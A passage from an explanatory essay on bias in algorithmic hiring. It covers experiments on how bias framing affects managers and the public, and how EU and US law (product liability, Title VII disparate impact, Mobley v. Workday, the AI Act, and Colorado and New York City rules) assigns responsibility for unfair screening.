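But men's errors tended to resemble other men's errors, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. If two models' errors have the same variance and a correlation of r, averaging their predictions leaves (1 + r)/2 of that variance, which is 80% when r is 0.6 and 50% when r is 0. A mixed team may therefore do better even if its members feel no more responsible for bias than anyone else does.

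About four-fifths of the participants were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a university, and half of these had less than about eight months' work experience. The rest were freelancers with a median of three years' experience. No participant had to explain a rejection to an applicant. The task also had an objective answer, whereas the developer of the hiring screen had only slanted ratings to work from.

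### Telling managers that bias is inescapable

Managers often decide whether anyone will use a system at all, and arguments about bias can affect that decision. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested two kinds of argument, one that algorithmic bias is inescapable and one that people should compare the algorithm with whatever it would replace.

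According to the study's *Online Appendix*, just under 500 people from an online panel imagined being executives in two cases. In one, a technology company's software scored job applicants, and 71% of the people it recommended for technical roles were men. In the other, a bank's software charged Black and Latino small-business borrowers about 3.2 basis points more interest than white borrowers, or $32 a year on a $100,000 loan. Before the second case, some participants read an opinion piece making one of the two arguments, and others read nothing.

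For each case, they rated how strongly they recommended the algorithm and how likely it was to cause trouble through lawsuits or bad publicity. They then imagined that their team had spent six months trying to make it fairer, and answered again. The estimated effects are in the study's own units, so only their relative sizes matter here:

| What changed | Recommendation to use the algorithm | Expected lawsuits or bad publicity |
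|---|---|---|
| Reading that bias is inescapable | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Reading that one should compare with the status quo | +0.19 | −0.12 |
| Imagining six months of work on fairness | +0.27 | −0.61 |

Reading that bias is inescapable therefore reduced support for the algorithm by about as much as six months of repair work increased it, and the imagined repair didn't weaken the article's effect. The comparison article's effect on recommendations and the fatalist article's effect on expected lawsuits are less certain. Each could be due to chance, with odds of roughly one in twelve. The difference between the two articles' effects on recommendations is far too large to be due to chance.

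The paper's summary describes managers who "abandon AI for manual review by humans", which is a stronger claim than the appendix supports. When participants had to choose between adopting the algorithm and keeping the existing process, the fatalist article had no statistically clear effect. The estimates for this question are also odd, because in every treatment the effect after the imagined repair is the same size as the effect before it, but in the opposite direction. This may come from how the researchers coded the answers, and the ratings are safer to rely on.

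Nissenbaum worried that people who think bugs are inevitable stop expecting anyone to answer for them. These participants instead became warier of the algorithm and, if anything, expected more trouble from it. But their caution didn't necessarily help the people affected, because the existing process could be worse. Seeing figures for that process raised participants' recommendations by 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the imagined repair among those who hadn't seen them. The appendix also implies that readers of the fatalist article were less likely to look at the comparison. Like Amsterdam's officials, they could turn down a biased algorithm and go back to a human process they had examined less closely.

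Someone who agrees with Narayanan might reply that smaller gaps aren't the only reason to prefer one process over another. An applicant may be able to argue with a recruiter, and the cases didn't cover appeals. The executives were also imaginary, and although about half the participants said they made, or might make, decisions like these in their own jobs, none had to face an applicant or a lawyer afterwards.

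A second experiment, also with just under 500 people, suggests that such views change easily. Participants read an assessment by an expert called Taylor, who either favoured or criticised the algorithm. The favourable assessment produced recommendations 1.1 units higher than the critical one. This was about four times the effect of the imagined repair, so a vendor may find it cheaper to hire a favourable expert than to fund six months of engineering. Making the argument look more scientific, partly by giving Taylor a doctorate in physics instead of sociology, had no clear effect of its own on how strongly people recommended the algorithm before the repair.

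### Whom the public blames

Managers who expect lawsuits are guessing how other people will react. In 2022 Yochanan Bigman and colleagues published eight studies of those reactions. Participants read that either a person or an algorithm had discriminated against women in hiring. Those who read about an algorithm were less outraged and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. One sample consisted of people who worked in technology.

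Bigman and colleagues conclude that people were less angry because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

The participants were right that a hiring screen has no prejudice, but we can infer little about the company from that. Replacing a biased recruiter with a screen that learned from her doesn't remove her bias, yet it may reduce the public's anger at her employer. Nissenbaum's warning about blaming the computer applies more to these results than to the managers' experiment.

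Less outrage also means less outside pressure, and the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said such pressure was what made their companies act. It isn't clear how well the laboratory findings apply to real scandals. Jacky Alciné's screenshot made many people angry. Reading a short description of a stranger's rejection is a milder experience than seeing an insult in one's own photo album, and campaigners can draw attention to the people who released an algorithm, who can have motives even though the algorithm has none.

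### Whether the word "bug" changes anything

The evidence doesn't establish that developers who call unfairness a bug feel less responsible for it. The surveys and interviews link felt responsibility to people's roles, their beliefs about technology, how they divide up the work and what their employers reward, but can't show which of these causes which. The two experiments do show causes, but one measured engineers' effort and predictions, and the other measured what people recommended. Neither measured how responsible participants felt or varied the use of the word "bug".

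Asking participants to imagine six months of repair comes closest to the defect framing, because it invited them to think of unfairness as something a team can fix. They then recommended the algorithm more strongly and expected far fewer lawsuits, although nobody had shown that the repair worked. This could be complacency, or it could be a sensible response, because a team that spends six months on a problem usually makes some progress. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order, so some participants may have thought they were supposed to be more positive the second time.

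Researchers could test this directly by giving developers the hiring screen, its training data and the same table of error rates. Half would receive a bug report asking them to correct the gap. The other half would receive a letter saying that rejected applicants had complained and that the developers must explain the gap to a panel. Both groups would need the same deadline, pay and order of facts, or differences in those might explain the result.

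Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the panel, because expecting to face questions is different from reading the word "accountable". A third group could get both the bug report and the panel. If that group did as well as the people who received the letter, companies could keep their bug trackers and add someone who asks questions.

Developers' actions would be more informative than their reports of how they feel. The researchers could record who asks how the managers produced the ratings, who replaces the label, and who suggests contacting the people already rejected. If half the developers with a bug report asked about the ratings, the researchers would need nearly 390 developers in each of the two groups to detect a rise to 60% among those with the letter. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical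 significance. The two groups together would include about twice as many developers as the whole maths-test experiment.

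## How law divides the same harm between defect, discrimination and duty of care

Developers can have legal duties whether or not they feel responsible for unfairness, and those duties depend on how lawyers classify the harm. A court looks for a defect in a product liability case, while in a discrimination case it asks whether an employer's practice put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Other laws require companies to do things such as check their data or tell applicants about an algorithm, even if nobody has shown that the system is unfair.

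### A defective product

In the European Union, people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The original rules date from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether they covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. National governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

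Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider factors such as how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it keeps learning after release, and the specific needs of its intended users. A developer therefore can't avoid the safety requirement by leaving it out of the contract. But the requirement covers safety, and an unfair system can still be safe.

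Article 6 limits the harms that count to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that discrimination, privacy violations and purely economic losses don't create liability by themselves. Victims may still claim under other laws.

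A qualified woman from group B who misses the shortlist has lost the chance of a job, which isn't on the list, so she can't use the directive against the developer even if everyone agrees that the screen has a fairness bug. A dark-skinned patient in the earlier skin cancer example might be able to. If the program, which was less accurate on darker skin, misses her tumour and the delay makes her illness worse, she has a physical injury. The difference in accuracy would then help her argue that the program was less safe than she was entitled to expect.

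Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence, which countries may restrict, resembles the argument from inevitability. The test is what the field knew, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. The defence should rarely cover a gap in error rates that published methods of comparison would have revealed.

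### Compensation without fault

Cooper and colleagues argue for wider use of strict liability, or liability without fault. When victims can't show which of many contributors was at fault, they bear the loss themselves, and it looks like bad luck. Strict liability would shift that loss to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm and give them a reason to take extraordinary care.

The hiring example shows how this could change a developer's decisions. Slanted ratings in the test file hid the gap, so a conscientious developer found nothing wrong. If the developer has to pay only for carelessness, it will probably pay nothing, however many hiring rounds go by. If it must instead pay $1,000 for each of the 20 qualified people who miss the shortlist because of the disparity, each round costs it $20,000, and a $15,000 set of work samples would pay for itself in the first round. The developer then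 has a reason to buy the samples even though nobody could call it careless for not doing so.

But it isn't obvious whether the developer, who chose the label, or the employer, who knew the managers, is better placed to prevent the harm. A court would also have to decide whom to pay, as Birch did. These problems don't arise for hiring under the EU directive, because it doesn't cover this harm.

Cooper and colleagues include discrimination by automated systems among harms that are "not-yet-legally-cognizable", meaning that courts don't yet recognise them. This is roughly true of product liability but too pessimistic about employment law, where American courts have recognised unintentional discrimination for more than 50 years.

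### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of such a trait, and the person suing generally has to prove intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and nobody had shown that these requirements predicted job performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

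In the hiring example, nobody at the developer meant to disadvantage group B, and the screen doesn't use group membership, so a claim of disparate treatment would probably fail. The applicants could succeed with a claim of disparate impact, and they wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless.

Lawyers often start with the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The screen selects 12.5% of group B and 25% of group A, a ratio of 0.5, which is well below 0.8. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the screen treated the groups alike, a gap this large between groups of 200 and 400 would arise less than once in 2,000 times.

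The four-fifths rule requires no record of who is qualified, which makes it easy to apply but also easy to satisfy without shortlisting any more qualified people. The developer could meet it by shortlisting 15 more people from group B, all of them unqualified. Group B's selection rate would rise to 20%, but the screen would still reject 80 of the group's 100 qualified applicants. The employer couldn't lawfully do this by giving group B a lower cut-off score, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-offs by race or sex. That gives developers a reason to look for a better label.

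Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't decide the case. Once applicants have shown that a practice causes a disparity, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt another practice that would meet its needs with less disparity.

### When a better model exists

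Suppose a screen trained on work samples would close the gap, as Alder's did, with no loss of precision. An employer that knows this and keeps the old screen has a weak case unless the work samples are very expensive, because it has a legal duty to close the gap when it can do so this way.

A better alternative can decide a disparate impact case in the applicants' favor, but under the EU product liability directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

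Alternatives are common in machine learning because many different models can be about equally accurate. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should therefore have a duty to search for less discriminatory models before they deploy a system. Without this duty, a developer could stop at the first accurate model it finds.

*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, 2024) examines how far such a search can go. One difficulty is that, with hindsight, someone can almost always construct a model with a smaller gap for a fixed set of past applicants. At the extreme, the model could be a list of the names of qualified people whom the old screen rejected, which wouldn't help with new applicants. So a proposed alternative has to work on people who weren't in the data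 used to build it.

Arithmetic also limits which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. Suppose only 60 of group B's 200 applicants are qualified. A perfect screen would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule. The most accurate way to reach 0.8 is to add 20 unqualified people from group B, which reduces accuracy from 100% to about 97%. Running a search algorithm can't resolve the legal question of whether an employer should have to accept that reduction.

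Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding a less discriminatory model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. A less discriminatory model can also satisfy the business while making its customers worse off. For example, a lender might narrow a gap in approvals by lending to people who will default, which could harm the group the change is meant to help.

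Despite these limits, Laufer and colleagues found that strategies that require few resources are often very effective at finding models with smaller gaps, so worst-case difficulty is a poor excuse for a company not to search. Their later paper, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), concludes that no purely numerical definition is enough and that courts need a standard of reasonableness. This brings back the standard of care, because someone has to decide how much searching a competent developer would do.

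The statute's word "refuses" is a bigger problem. If an employer can refuse only an alternative that someone has shown it, an employer that never looks for alternatives may face less legal risk than one that finds an alternative and hesitates over the cost.

### Mobley v. Workday

Title VII applies to employers, but the developer usually chooses the label and trains the model. A California case may establish whether a developer can also be liable. Workday sells software that helps companies manage job applications. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), he alleges that he applied for one job at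 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

The relevant statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, in Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin held that a software company can be such an agent if employers hand it part of their traditional role, such as rejecting applicants. She let the disparate impact claims proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. At that stage she had to assume Mobley's factual allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

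Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. In it, a vendor designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy the tool don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the scheme to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable as an agent, nobody would be.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, considers the objection that vendors can't be employers' agents because an agent must be under someone's control, and employers can't inspect a vendor's decision rules. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if employers rarely use it. They have that right because they can reconfigure the software, override its recommendations or end the contract. On this view, a vendor that scores applications would be an agent, but one that only stores them would not.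 The distinction seems sensible, although a vendor that lets customers adjust the scoring could fall in between.

In June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under this law wouldn't depend on whether its customers are liable. If the applicants prove their case, Workday will be liable for its own conduct.

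Getting the evidence is harder. In May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the applicants' request for the results of Workday's bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. Some of the customers had told them to ask Workday, but the judge found that Workday didn't control the data.

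Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to run bias tests under lawyers' direction so that the results stay confidential. This weakens the argument that recording a fairness bug creates evidence. The advice could also discourage repairs, since a company that gives the results to its engineers to fix the product may find it harder to keep the results confidential. Workday's test data stayed private partly because the company said the tests were for legal advice and not for business use.

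More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age discrimination. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and refuse permission for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that no evidence shows its AI features ever scored most of these people. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't.

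That comparison would be strong evidence only if it covered everyone who applied. People who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, so their outcomes would probably be similar whether or not the software was biased. The applicants' evidence also has a gap, because the data they obtained doesn't include anyone's age, so their expert couldn't analyse it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

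### The federal retreat

Federal agencies used to be an important forum for disparate impact complaints, but Chang lists how they withdrew in 2025. In January, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April, an executive order directed agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. In December, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

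None of this changed the text of Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they have to notice a pattern and find the money to prove it. Mobley could point to more than 100 rejections, whereas someone who applies to one employer sees only one decision.

Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim. HR Dive reports that Workday cited decisions by the federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits. The California court reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. An older applicant in Chicago may therefore have no claim against a screen that an applicant in San Francisco can challenge.

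In the European Union, national laws against indirect discrimination work similarly to disparate impact. The woman from group B who couldn't use the product directive could sue the employer under those laws, but she would still need evidence of how the screen treated other people.

### Checking the data before release

The EU's AI Act requires some of the checks that would produce such evidence. It classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, and Article 10 sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk systems. The provider, usually the developer, must examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

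Article 10 also covers where data comes from and what it is supposed to measure. In the hiring example, the developer would have to consider whether managers' ratings measure merit, a question nobody had been responsible for asking. The developer may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Without that permission, it might be unable to compare the groups.

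These duties were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act. On the Commission's timetable, the developer of the hiring screen has another year before anyone can enforce Article 10 against it.

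Article 10 sets no maximum acceptable gap. A developer could examine the ratings, record a plausible reason for trusting them and still release a screen that rejects 80% of group B's qualified applicants. A regulator could then question that reason, which the applicants couldn't do on their own.

### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI. The law would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. This standard is much like the one doctors are held to, and it would have applied even if a company never meant to discriminate.

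Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the governor signed a replacement the next month without the duty to prevent discrimination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

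Colorado's replacement law is mostly about explanations. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its main duties. The developer must tell the deployer the system's purpose, its known limits and the kinds of data used to train it. The deployer must tell people that it is using such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it, and the person can ask for a human review.

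A rejected applicant from group B would therefore get an explanation and a way to challenge the result, both of which the defect framing tends to leave out. But the reviewer works for the employer and could be one of the managers whose ratings caused the problem. The explanation is also about the applicant's own case, so it may not show that the screen rejects 80% of the qualified people in her group.

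She can't sue under the new law because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless it acted deliberately or repeatedly. She can still sue under the state's existing discrimination law, and the court will divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault. The developer is responsible only if the deployer used the system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discriminatory acts.

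The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this phrase is undefined and not binding. Applicants also have reason to worry, because companies seldom intend the unfairness their systems learn from old records.

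Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). This means they can't defend themselves in court with the excuse that Nissenbaum called blaming the computer.

### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, relies on public disclosure. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have an independent auditor test it each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit reports each group's selection rate or scoring rate as a share of the highest group's rate.

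The published ratio for the hiring screen would be 0.5. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using the screen without violating that law. The ratio might still help a rejected applicant bring a claim under Title VII. The audit doesn't have to test whether the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that chose applicants at random would also pass.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audit reports and 13 had published notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its tool matters enough to a decision for the law to apply, and outsiders can't see how it uses the tool. An employer with bad results has a clear reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

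Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day can count separately, but someone has to find the violation first. The state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where city officials had found one. The city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, which isn't surprising if applicants don't know when employers use them.

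### What a correction leaves unsettled

Suppose the developer replaces the label tomorrow and the gap disappears. What the companies still owe for the earlier unfairness depends on which law applies:

| Law | Who answers, and to whom | For what | What remains after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | The manufacturer, to the injured person | Physical injury and the other listed harms from an unsafe product | Compensation for people already harmed |
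| US disparate impact law (Title VII) | The employer, and perhaps the software vendor, to applicants and the EEOC | A practice with an unjustified unequal effect | Possible back pay and job offers, but no damages for distress |
| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Mainly the provider, to national regulators | Failing to check the data, among other duties | A possible fine, but no compensation under the Act |
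| Colorado's new law, from 2027 | The developer and deployer, to the attorney general | Missing documents, notices, explanations or reviews | Often nothing if they fix the violation within 60 days, though discrimination claims can continue |
| Local Law 144 | The employer, to the city | Using a tool without an audit, published results or notice | Possible penalties for earlier violations, but the law never required the correction |

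If the qualified people in group B live in the United States, disparate impact law is the only law in the table that could get them a job or back pay for the hiring round they applied in.
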